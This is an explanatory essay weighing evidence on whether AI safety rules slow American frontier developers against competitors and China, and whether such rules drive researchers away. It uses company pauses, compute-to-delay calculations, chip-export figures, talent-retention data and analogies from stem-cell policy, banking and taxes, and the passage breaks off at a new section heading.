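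In September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. It later said it had done so despite losing ground to competitors, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. The company also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". This is good evidence for the first premise of the competitive argument, that safety requirements slow developers down.

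The evidence that OpenAI lost its position is weaker. In November, Zvi's *AI #195* reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a capabilities index from the research group Epoch AI and was three points behind on another index. The pauses therefore didn't remove OpenAI from the top group, although it might have been ahead without them, and Anthropic had been slowing some of its own work.

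OpenAI had also fallen behind earlier for reasons unrelated to safety rules. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* quotes Sam Altman blaming "missteps" in product direction and in pretraining, the first main stage of training a model. By then, Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion, compared with about $40 billion for OpenAI. A developer that blames a safety requirement for falling behind should have to show that ordinary business mistakes don't explain it just as well.

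*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic saw no need to pause in August. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by the end of November, the company had moved the pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It also reports that Anthropic stopped the general release of new frontier models until its software for detecting misuse improved, which delayed some launches. Dozens of technical staff who had been making its models more capable switched to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were following them.

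Anthropic also waits 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve future models. That should delay progress by less than 14 days, because staff can keep working with older models and can use the new one for safety research. Dario Amodei called the wait an experiment and said it might get longer.

Outsiders can't verify much of this. Tech Trenches, a skeptical blog, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company released products such as Claude Opus 5.5 while calling for a slower pace. But Anthropic had already told prospective investors in an October filing that it had delayed pretraining by "more than a month". Because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk, even Tech Trenches believes the company delayed something.

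Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement, to close at $106.45, according to the Associated Press report on WPXI. A fall would have suggested that investors expected Anthropic to lose its lead because of the delay, but the rise doesn't show that they thought the delay was harmless. Index funds had to buy the stock because MSCI was adding it to its global indexes at that day's close. Investors could also have read about the delay in October, and the shares had been trading for only eleven days.

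Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, starting just before ChatGPT came out. He said the delay had "real commercial consequences", and it probably did, since ChatGPT became the best-known chatbot. Yet by 2026 Anthropic's revenue was larger than OpenAI's. A developer can therefore lose six months at an important moment and still take the lead later. This one recovery doesn't show that delays are harmless, because companies that fall behind for good attract less attention.

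### Converting cost into days

A cost in dollars or computing power becomes useful for the competitive argument once it is converted into time. Suppose that the computing power used to train leading models grows fivefold a year, roughly the pace of recent years. A developer that gives up a share x of its computing power has only 1 − x of what it would otherwise have, so it reaches any given level later. The delay, t, is the number of days that growth needs to make up the difference:

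5^(t/365) = 1/(1 − x)

Solving for t gives:

t = 365 × ln(1/(1 − x)) / ln 5

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If x is 10%, for example, the developer's computing power must grow by about 11% to get back to where it would have been, which takes 24 days.

| Share of computing power lost | Delay |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (Alexander's figure for testing alone) | About 5 hours |
| 1% (his figure with staff and delay included) | 2 days |
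| 2% (with audits and chip tracking added) | 5 days |
| 5% | 12 days |
| 10% | 24 days |
| 20% | 51 days |

Alexander's percentages are shares of training costs, so using them here assumes that the developer would otherwise have spent the money on computing power. The delay doesn't grow if the share stays constant. A developer that gives up 10% every year is always 24 days behind where it would have been, because its computing power still grows fivefold a year.

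OpenAI's 20% overhead for monitoring applies only to the computing used to run the monitored models, so it doesn't belong in the last row. If those models used half of the company's computing power, monitoring them would use another tenth, and OpenAI would lose 24 days. Similarly, if OpenAI moved 5% to 10% of its computing power from capabilities to safety work, it would lose 12 to 24 days.

The formula can also convert a delay into an equivalent loss of computing power. Anthropic's six-week delay is equivalent to losing 17% of its computing power, and a delay of 60 to 90 days is equivalent to losing between 23% and 33%. Making developers wait therefore slows them far more than making them test and report, so an official who wants a rule to slow developers as little as possible should first check whether it stops work.

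The results also depend on how fast computing power grows. Losing 10% of its computing power sets a developer back 35 days if computing power grows threefold a year and 17 days if it grows tenfold.

The formula leaves out anything that doesn't use computing power, such as the engineering projects OpenAI paused. It also omits limits on how a model learns. OpenAI now believes it should train frontier models without live internet access, which might make some skills harder to teach however many chips the company has. Better algorithms also drive progress, and researchers with less computing power for experiments may discover fewer of them.

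A safety requirement that holds up a whole project has a different effect from one that steadily reduces computing power. A two-week safety test can delay a release by two weeks even if it uses almost no computing power. If every new model is delayed by six weeks, the developer is six weeks behind after the first model and twelve after the second. The progress lost in each week of delay may also be growing. METR, after reviewing Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay in late 2026 lost about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in late 2025.

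### What a safeguard can save

OpenAI lost time in August partly because it was adding safeguards and partly because its earlier ones had failed. After the Hugging Face break-in, it had to stop work while it investigated and rebuilt its research systems. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power for the investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is not far below the $25 million that Alexander allowed for safety testing, and it excludes the paused training and the engineers' time. Attributing the whole delay to safety measures would overstate how much they slow a developer, because part of it came from an accident that the new safeguards are meant to keep from happening again.

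Whether a safeguard saves time overall depends on how long it delays the developer and how likely the accident it is meant to prevent is. Suppose that better containment uses 1% of a developer's computing power, which delays its work by about two days, and that an accident would stop work for two weeks. The safeguard saves time if it lowers the chance of an accident by more than about 16 percentage points. If it used 10% of computing power, the delay would be 24 days, longer than the stoppage, so a developer that cared only about speed would not adopt it. The public might still want the safeguard because the developer doesn't bear all the harm from an accident. Hugging Face, for example, also had to deal with the break-in.

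Alexander makes two similar arguments about whole countries. First, SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect their models' weights, and better protection also keeps Chinese spies from stealing them. Second, a small disaster could cause a panic that leads to much harsher rules, as the September 11 attacks did for aviation, so a light rule that makes a disaster less likely may prevent them. For these reasons, he thinks it's too early to know whether safety rules would slow America down relative to China or speed it up.

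Strange Loop Canon answers the theft argument by noting that developers already have a strong reason to protect weights worth billions of dollars. A rule should get credit only for the security it adds to what they would have bought anyway. The blog also questions whether Chinese progress depends much on stolen weights. Alexander's argument about panic is harder to test, but the Hugging Face break-in partly fits it. Nobody died, and within weeks OpenAI adopted restrictions far more expensive than anything in SB 53.

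### How long is the lead?

Amodei estimates, according to WPXI, that the American lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months and that American developers are usually within a few months of each other. A six-week delay can easily change the order among companies this close, so a developer that slows down alone can reasonably worry about its domestic rivals. A law that binds them all removes most of that worry, and an agreement might too. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on such limits, with safeguards required before each step up in capability.

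The lead over China is harder to estimate. Alexander wrote in 2025 that America had about ten times as much computing power, which he considered equivalent to a lead of one or two years. The formula above gives 17 months. Amodei's range is shorter, perhaps because Chinese developers make up part of the gap by copying American methods. Alexander also wrote that most advances in one country quickly reach the other. If so, computing power affects the lead less than the formula implies.

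Zvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei says, especially if the question is whether China would advance the frontier by itself. A developer that can match last winter's best American model this autumn may not know how to build the next one. The competitive argument depends more on how long China would need to overtake America than on how long it needs to match an existing model, and overtaking could take much longer.

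Even if the lead is only six to 12 months, as Amodei estimates, the less demanding requirements barely reduce it. Alexander's 2% figure amounts to a five-day delay, at most 3% of a six-month lead. Giving up 10% of computing power uses up 7% to 13% of the lead, and a six-week delay uses up 12% to 23%.

A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, like the one Amodei has proposed for models that help build their successors, could use up much more of the lead. If each day of waiting delayed the successor by a day, the wait would use between a sixth and half of the lead. The actual loss should be smaller because developers could do other work while they waited, as Anthropic does during its 14 days. But the wait would recur with every generation. Two 90-day waits that each caused a full delay would total about six months, which is the whole lead at the lower end of Amodei's range.

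An opponent of such a law therefore has a serious argument, but its strength depends on how much work would stop and whether Chinese developers would keep moving at the same speed while the Americans waited. If Chinese developers rely on American releases to learn what works, as DeepSeek may have done with o1, delaying those releases slows them too. Congress could partly address the objection by capping the total number of waiting days in a year.

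How much a lost month matters also depends on whether self-improving AI would give the first country to build it a lasting lead, which Arbel and Tokson doubt. Strange Loop Canon sets out this and other possibilities as a decision tree. In the worst case, the race is close and every month matters, but if America has a durable advantage, developers could be six months slower without much harm. The blog gives four levels to each of five uncertain factors, including how fast AI improves and how soon China catches up. Alexander's conclusion holds in only some of the 1,024 resulting futures. Claude chose the probabilities, and the blog does not claim that they are accurate.

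A reader of the blog questioned the most alarming scenario, arguing that a company whose system starts improving itself first may soon be a million times more capable than its rivals but still only a few months ahead. If a rival's system then improves faster, the rival can overtake it. The reader acknowledged that the rival might not catch up if the first company used its position to buy up the chips that everyone else needs.

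### Chip exports as a comparison

Alexander compares safety rules with chip exports, which he thinks affect the lead over China far more. He cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of the computing power each country would add in 2026. With no smuggling, America would add 31 times as much as China. If smuggling continued at its usual rate, the ratio would fall to ten. It would fall to about two if Washington also approved the advanced chip sales it was then considering.

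By the same formula, a fivefold fall in the ratio, from ten to two, shortens the lead by a full year. Smuggling alone, which lowers the ratio from 31 to ten, shortens it by more than eight months. Alexander's upper estimate for safety rules was five days. These ratios compare the computing power each country adds in one year, not its total, so the lead would shrink gradually. But even if the projections are several times too large, chip policy affects the lead much more than testing and reporting requirements do. Of the requirements considered here, only a recurring 90-day wait would have an effect nearly as large.

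Some people who oppose safety rules on competitive grounds also favor selling chips to China. David Sacks has argued that having Chinese AI run on American chips is better than giving China a reason to build its own. Alexander replies that China wants to be self-sufficient anyway and would use American chips while it developed its own. Strange Loop Canon agrees that chip embargoes are probably good but says they help the Chinese chipmaker Huawei.

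Enforcing the existing export controls on chips would be a cheap way to protect the lead. Alexander says the Bureau of Industry and Security, which is responsible for stopping smuggling, has about $50 million a year for its work on chips, only twice what he allowed for safety testing at one company.

### China's rules and aims

China has required companies to file certain recommendation algorithms with the government since 2022 and to label AI-generated content since September 2025. The security assessments that delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot are part of China's rules for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023.

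Those 2023 rules do not cover research and development that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public. A Chinese developer can therefore train a model, and use it to help build the next one, without the assessment, so the rules delay products more than research. They count against the claim that only Americans face red tape before a release, but they do little to answer objections to a waiting period between model generations, because China is not known to require one.

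Whether China is trying to win the same race is a separate question. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* examines the Chinese government's published plans. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national strategy for AI, does not mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at most kinds of work. It focuses on spreading AI through existing industries, with economic growth and an aging population as the most urgent concerns. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI.

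Spending in China is consistent with the government's plans. Transformer reports that the government has made no concerted effort to centralize computing power, which it would have to do to build such a system at scale. The Chinese developer Zhipu raised about $2 billion from funding rounds and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Transformer's main funder also supports work on catastrophic risks from AI, but anyone can check the government documents that Transformer cites.

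Alexander draws a similar conclusion from the strategy that some observers call "fast follow", in which China accepts models a year or two behind, tries to catch up in chips over a decade, and meanwhile uses AI in factories, robots and weapons. If this is China's plan, a small delay to the best American model wouldn't help it much. A rule that made it harder for American hospitals, schools and small businesses to use AI might help China more. Alexander's example is Colorado's 2024 law, now replaced, which required yearly assessments from institutions that used AI to make decisions about people.

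Strange Loop Canon argues that this argument relies too heavily on China's official statements. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, has said he believes in superintelligence, and Transformer adds that the heads of Zhipu and Alibaba have also said they want to build AGI. China doesn't always follow other countries, since it already leads in electric cars and solar panels. Most importantly, the Communist Party has often redirected money quickly after identifying a strategic opportunity. The published plans are good evidence of what China is doing now but weaker evidence of what it will do in three years. A move to centralize computing power would be an early sign of a change, and American officials could review their rules if that happened.

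American talk of a race may influence China's choices about AI safety. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its 2025 AI plan, which opens with the claim that America is in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant there said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safeguards. Alexander hopes that American safety rules would strengthen the Chinese officials who want their own. One remark at a conference is thin evidence, but if the effect is real, making the competitive argument makes it more likely that China will continue to have no similar requirement, which is the argument's third premise.

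### Can many small rules add up?

A developer may accept that a bill would slow it by two days and still oppose the bill because of the regulation that could follow. Strange Loop Canon calls regulation a ratchet, pointing to finance after the 2008 crisis, aviation after 2001 and drug approval. In each case, it argues, sensible rules created an apparatus that then expanded. State AI laws already cover deepfakes, training data and chatbots that must identify themselves, and each requires a different kind of compliance.

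Alexander considers this possibility too, imagining that he is wrong by a factor of ten, so that a rule costs 10% instead of 1%, and that there are ten such rules. By the formula, ten rules that each take 1% of a developer's remaining computing power would delay the developer by 23 days in total. Ten rules that each take 10% would cause a delay of 239 days, or nearly eight months, which would wipe out the lead at the lower end of Amodei's range.

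The ratchet is therefore a good reason to add up the delay from all rules together, but a weaker reason to reject a rule that adds little delay. Defeating a 1% rule saves about two days and does little to stop a later legislature from passing a 10% rule, especially after an accident that the 1% rule might have prevented. Strange Loop Canon itself says that most current proposals don't yet seem to hold America back much, and calls for debate about specific rules instead of regulation in general. Lawmakers could address the remaining worry by giving each new duty an expiry date and requiring an estimate of the total delay, in days, before they renew it.

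## Do researchers leave when safety requirements tighten?

The talent argument includes three predictions: researchers will leave a state or country because of its laws, they will leave a strict company for a laxer one, or they will stay but work less well. Checking the first requires counting researchers before and after a law takes effect and comparing the change with places that have no such law. Checking the second requires knowing who moves between companies, which companies are stricter, and why people move. Data on departures can't test the third, because a company can keep every researcher and still get less work out of them.

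OpenAI's 2024 letter about engineers leaving California made the first prediction. The other two are most plausible for information security rules, because these affect what researchers can open, copy and discuss every day. A law like SB 53 mostly creates work for the people who write frameworks and incident reports.

### How security rules could drive researchers away

Miles Brundage wants stricter security but takes this worry seriously in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, an essay he wrote in early 2025, a few months after leaving a policy job at OpenAI. By "security doomers" he means people who think that nobody can protect AI systems from theft by a capable state, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile.

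Brundage accepted that security measures can hinder research. Restricting access to a model's weights makes it harder for some employees to contribute, and dividing knowledge of a company's methods among separate teams leaves fewer people looking at each problem. He also thought that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so a measure would be "simply untenable" if it slowed research by half, or annoyed researchers so much that they all joined a nearby competitor or left the country.

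But Brundage says most security measures have a much smaller effect than that. Introducing them all at once would be disruptive, so companies tighten security gradually and do as much as they think they can manage. He expects this won't be enough to stop a capable state.

He proposes protecting the weights and giving up on protecting most other secrets. Researchers take ideas with them when they change jobs, so he thinks protecting a large share of a company's algorithmic secrets would be too burdensome. Weights are easier to guard because the files are large. A model with a trillion parameters takes up a few terabytes, and a data center can limit how fast data leaves it. Almost nobody needs direct access to the file, including researchers, who can run and adjust the model through a controlled interface. A rule requiring these protections would secure what a thief most wants while changing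 little about researchers' daily work.

Brundage also argues that companies shouldn't have to pay for all of this alone. Governments could fund research on confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it, and support secure interface designs that any developer could copy. He points to single sign-on, which lets people use one login for many services, as a security measure that also made work easier. If costs fall this way, a company that can't afford a safeguard today may be able to in two years, which is a reason to delay a security rule but not to abandon it.

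His account is an insider's judgment, and he gives no count of researchers who left over security. It also describes a company that acts alone. Researchers can avoid strict rules by moving to a competitor only if that competitor's rules are looser, so if a law bound every American developer, they would have to go abroad to avoid it.

### Vetting a workforce with many non-citizens

Much of this workforce could realistically move abroad. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Brundage considers it unworkable to require a security clearance for everyone at a frontier developer, because so many non-citizens are critical to these companies. He writes that such extreme measures could destroy the advantage they are supposed to protect, a downside he calls "potentially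 infinite".

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no way to screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on June 30. The employees' loss of access supports the third prediction, that people work less well, but the controls ended too soon to show whether anyone would have left because of them.

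Just Security recommends vetting people according to the damage they could do. Most employees would need only a check of their legal status and a search of government watch lists. Those who work with unreleased models or test them for weapons-related abilities would answer questions about travel, business ties and contacts in certain countries. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the strictest checks. Defense contractors and chip companies have managed foreign employees' access to controlled technology for decades.

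Some researchers would still face restrictions. Export rules let companies share certain controlled technology with citizens of partner countries without a license, but no comparable exception covers Chinese citizens, who are the largest group of elite AI researchers trained abroad. The government's policy is to refuse all licenses to share technical data about weapons with them. According to Just Security, developers would probably have to keep some employees away from certain weapons tests, but not from models in general.

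The article warns that treating every foreigner as a risk would push researchers abroad, and that China is the main alternative. It cites a finding that 72% of AI researchers educated in China now work at American institutions. This figure shows how many people a blanket ban might affect, but not how many would leave. The warning applies much more to security rules that sort people by nationality than to safety requirements in general, because testing a model for dangerous abilities doesn't require knowing anyone's nationality.

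### Did engineers leave California?

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The available figures show no exodus of AI specialists, but they are weak evidence of the law's effect.

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through online profiles, published a baseline four months before the signing. It found that more than 65% of AI engineers worked in the San Francisco and New York areas. Texas was an obvious destination for companies avoiding Californian rules, but headcount at its venture-backed start-ups fell by 6% in Austin and 10.9% in Houston during 2024, when SB 1047's opponents were predicting that companies would leave California.

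Estrada (2026), in *New York added 30,640 tech workers in 3 years*, cites figures from the property company CBRE showing that the San Francisco Bay Area lost 23,900 technology workers between 2022 and 2025, leaving it with 375,730. New York overtook it for the first time in the 13 years of CBRE's report. Layoffs are a more likely explanation than safety requirements, because the period ended before California's SB 53 took effect and New York passed its own frontier AI law in 2025. The technology industry, which directly employs 61% of the Bay Area's technology workers, has shed jobs since 2022, while finance, insurance and real estate companies have added technology staff.

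In AI alone, the Bay Area was still ahead in mid-2026, with more AI specialists than any other area and a higher concentration of AI job postings than New York (26% compared with 17%). The number of workers with AI skills in the United States and Canada had grown by 45% in a year, to 751,000. However, these categories are far broader than frontier research, so a few hundred of the most sought-after researchers could leave the state without noticeably changing the totals.

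Office locations and investment don't suggest that companies are leaving either. Just Security noted after the June 2026 episode that most frontier developers are headquartered in California. Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco, had a record stock market debut in November, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks*. But demand for AI has grown so fast that it could hide a modest loss caused by the law, and investors can put money into a Californian company that opens its next laboratory elsewhere.

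The largest gap in the evidence concerns SB 1047, the bill that people said would drive engineers away. Newsom vetoed it, so nobody can know how many would have left. An engineer who would have left over SB 1047 may not mind SB 53, which is weaker. The lack of an exodus after SB 53 is evidence against predictions that any state rule would cause one, but it doesn't refute the prediction about SB 1047.

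SB 53 allows a better test than a before-and-after comparison. Its heavier duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, so a researcher could compare where companies above and below that threshold place new research jobs. If the law drives researchers away, the share of new jobs in California should fall at the larger companies after January 2026 and hold steady at the smaller ones. The result would be uncertain because there are few frontier developers, but it would separate the law's effect from the effects of layoffs and the AI boom.

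### Movement between AI companies

In May 2025, SignalFire reported that Anthropic had the best retention of the companies it compared, even though Anthropic had published the first safety policy of its kind and applied a stricter security standard to its newest model that same month. This suggests that researchers don't generally avoid strict companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports newer figures from the data company Zeki on how many research and engineering staff each company hired for every one who left.

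| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire, 2025) | Hires per departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

The two columns measure different things. SignalFire's retention rates cover all kinds of employees and depend on what people write in their LinkedIn profiles. Its figure for Meta covers the whole company, not just its AI staff. Zeki's ratio depends heavily on growth, because a fast-growing company hires many people for each one who leaves, even if it loses staff at an ordinary rate.

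A simple calculation can remove most of the effect of growth. If r is the number of hires per departure and g is the yearly growth in headcount, then departures as a share of the starting headcount, d, are:

d = g/(r − 1)

Zeki estimates that research and engineering headcount has grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI. If 2025 was a typical year, Anthropic lost staff equal to about 7% of its starting headcount and OpenAI about 21%. On these figures, Anthropic's retention advantage shrinks from roughly fourfold to threefold.

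SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the reverse, and almost 11 times as likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic. Differences in company size explain some of this. If OpenAI had three times as many engineers as Anthropic and both companies lost the same share to each other, three engineers would move to Anthropic for every one who moved to OpenAI. A ratio of eight to one would still mean that an engineer at OpenAI was between two and three times as likely to switch as one at Anthropic.

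These figures contradict the claim that a strict safety policy makes it impossible to keep good researchers. They don't prove that strictness attracts people, because Anthropic differed from its rivals in many other ways. SignalFire attributes Anthropic's retention to its culture of debate, the freedom it gives researchers, its flexible working arrangements and the popularity of its Claude models among developers. Perhaps Anthropic would have kept more people with looser rules. SignalFire's 2026 report doesn't update the retention rates for individual AI companies, so there is no matching figure for the period after Anthropic removed its promise to pause.

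### What researchers say about their choices

The five current and former DeepMind employees who spoke to Nolan mentioned money, low morale and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. Rivals such as Meta and Microsoft offered large amounts of cash, while OpenAI and Anthropic could offer shares before a stock market listing. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

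DeepMind's own publication rules may also have driven people away. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a tougher review of research papers and a six-month embargo on some of them, to stop competitors from benefiting. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that the company's hiring advantage shrank over the same period. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

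These departures are the best evidence from the AI companies for the talent argument, since they suggest that researchers object to rules that stop them from doing the work they came to do. But DeepMind adopted the embargo for commercial reasons, and its move toward products happened at about the same time. It is also unclear whether the researchers who left gained much freedom to publish, because OpenAI, for one, keeps many of its methods secret. A safety rule that delayed publication might have a similar effect, but a rule that required more testing before a product launch would not affect publication.

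Pay probably affects whether researchers leave more than most safety rules do. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for researchers in 2025 pushed pay packages for the most elite into the hundreds of millions of dollars. According to OODA Loop, Dario Amodei said that year that Anthropic would not match Meta's highest offers, because this would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached, and that his employees were staying anyway. If people will turn down that much money for an employer they prefer, a company can probably persuade most of them to accept a slower approval process. A developer that can spend such sums on recruitment could also pay researchers a little more to put up with the inconvenience, which is a milder remedy than an exemption.

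### Leaving because safeguards are too weak

The people behind the best-known departures of 2026 wanted more caution, which contradicts the talent argument. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, writing that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He said incidents such as the Hugging Face hack had added to his worries until "eventually it kind of snapped", according to a New York Times report in The Irish Times. Colleagues agreed with him in private chats, and one wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public".

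David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its models, resigned weeks later. He wrote in the Atlantic that the company was rushing from one launch to the next and "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

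Earlier resignations had more varied causes. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left in February with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He didn't specify why he was going, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, so it is unclear whether he resigned over safety. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week because of its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, Tech Brew (2026) reported, so hers doesn't count as a resignation over safety.

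Most employees who share these worries have stayed and tried to change their companies. More than 1,000 people backed the petition "Pacing the Frontier", one of several letters signed by staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Curi reports that top researchers have enormous leverage because their skills are scarce. OpenAI's employees say they helped move the company from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. The company has since supported a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must embrace regulation to keep their best researchers.

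The investor's view is the talent argument in reverse, and the evidence for it is also thin. Curi notes that executives had other reasons to change course, including a political backlash and the safety incidents themselves. Far fewer people have resigned over risk than Anthropic and OpenAI hired in the same year, so weak safeguards haven't stopped either company from growing.

The people who sign petitions and publish resignation essays also select themselves. Zeki tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies. If all the signatories held such jobs, they would be about 5% of that group. The true share at the three companies named could be higher, because the ten include other employers, or lower, because some signatories may do different work. Some employees who did not sign may agree with the petition but fear for their careers, while others may think it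 is wrong.

A researcher who leaves because a company is reckless has a reason to tell the public, while one who leaves because the security rules are tiresome has little to gain from saying so and may tell a recruiter that the new job is more exciting. The press will therefore report many more departures over recklessness, even if both kinds are equally common. Confidential exit interviews that asked every leaver the same questions would be much better evidence, but the companies would have to conduct them and let an outsider see the results.

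Anonymous interviews reach more people but have a similar weakness. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some of them wanted training to stop, while others thought the problems could be fixed. So even sources willing to talk to a journalist about safety don't agree on how strict the rules should be.

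### The three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three researchers. It told AFP that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Fired 3 Staffers For Mishandling "Sensitive" Info*. Some of the work in question involved an outside organization that evaluates AI models.

At least two of the three employees OpenAI fired worked on safety, and all three had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). That timing made people wonder whether OpenAI was punishing dissent. KBC's *OpenAI fires workers for mishandling ‘sensitive information’* reports that the BBC understood they had not been fired for raising concerns. OpenAI hasn't said exactly what the sensitive information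 was, so outsiders can't judge how serious the breach was or whether the company would have treated other staff the same way.

If OpenAI's account is right, the case shows that a company can lose researchers because of a security rule even when none of them chooses to leave. It also shows how two safety requirements can conflict, since security rules limit what employees may share and outside evaluators need information that employees hold. A developer can reduce the conflict by specifying in advance what evaluators may see and who approves it.

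### Evidence from stem cells, bankers and taxes

Because AI laws are so new, studies of other fields may offer better evidence on whether rules make skilled people move. The closest parallel is stem-cell research. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still use newer lines if they found other money. Aaron Levine (2006), in *Research policy and the mobility of US stem cell scientists*, found that US stem-cell scientists were more likely to receive job offers from abroad than American researchers in less controversial areas of biomedicine.

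Levine's result supports the talent argument's third premise, that researchers have somewhere to go. But scientists who received offers didn't necessarily move, and foreign universities might have wanted stem-cell scientists anyway because the field was new and exciting. American states also competed for them. In 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research, so a scientist who moved there gained both funding and freedom from the federal limits, and it's hard to say which mattered more. A safety requirement for AI usually doesn't affect a developer's funding, so it should have a weaker effect than a rule that took away a scientist's main source of money.

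After the pathogen laws that followed the anthrax letters, the number of authors in the field kept growing, and the funding spent per paper rose. This fits the prediction that researchers stay but produce less for the same money, though the surge in biodefense funding probably explains part of both increases.

The European Union's cap on bankers' bonuses tested what happens when a rule makes a well-paid job less attractive. From 2014, a bonus could not exceed a banker's fixed pay, or twice that amount if shareholders approved. Banks warned that their best people would leave for financial centers outside Europe. *Compensation regulation in banking* (Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner, 2023) found that executive turnover at affected banks rose on average, but that chief executives of poorly performing banks accounted for the increase. Banks raised fixed pay to make up for the lost bonuses, and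 this was enough to keep most of the other executives.

This is evidence against the predicted exodus. However, the study found no sign that the bonus cap achieved one of its aims, which was to reduce risk-taking by banks. Britain abolished its version in October 2023, after regulators argued that it had pushed up fixed pay, which banks can't easily cut in a bad year. The comparison with AI is imperfect because an employer can replace a lost bonus with salary, but a researcher who loses access to the best models may not accept money instead.

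The strongest support for the talent argument comes from a study of taxes, *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners* (2017). Enrico Moretti and Daniel Wilson used American patent records from the late 1970s to 2010 to track whether star scientists, defined as the top 5% by number of patents, moved after one state's taxes changed relative to another's. When a tax change let scientists keep 1% more of their income in state B relative to state A, the flow from A to B eventually rose by about 1.8%. The moves came after the tax changes and not before, which makes it more likely that taxes caused them.

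This effect is large by the standards of migration research, but it applies to the number of people who move, and most people don't. Suppose that 40 out of 1,000 researchers leave a state in a normal year, and that a new safety law bothers them as much as a 1% pay cut. By Moretti and Wilson's estimate, fewer than one more would leave each year, or about eight more if the law bothered them as much as a 10% pay cut. Losing eight more a year could matter after several years, especially if the leavers were the most productive, so it would be useful to find out how much researchers dislike the law by asking them to choose between hypothetical jobs with different salaries and safety rules.

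Moretti and Wilson's results for corporate taxes are even more relevant to California. Some states tax a company partly according to its payroll in the state, and in those states higher corporate taxes drove scientists away. Other states count only the company's sales in the state, so moving employees elsewhere saves almost nothing, and the study found no effect there. SB 1047 would have worked like the second kind of tax, because it covered any developer that did business in California.

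## How can one tell whether a developer means what it says?

Three executives could predict that a bill will drive engineers out of the state, each for a different reason. The first has seen a staff survey in which almost nobody planned to leave, so he is lying. The second has never looked for evidence, but believes the prediction because her investors keep repeating it and it suits her company. The third opposes the bill because it would cost his company money, but he has checked the prediction and it is correct.

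A developer that lies about one figure gives officials good reason to distrust its others. But an official who rejects a developer's prediction that engineers will leave, just because the developer profits from making it, makes a mistake if the prediction is correct. The hardest case to identify is an executive who sincerely believes a claim because it is convenient. Her private emails would match her testimony, so only the way she reached her belief could reveal the bias, for instance if she never asked how many people had resigned over earlier rules.

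### Can people sincerely believe that someone else would do it?

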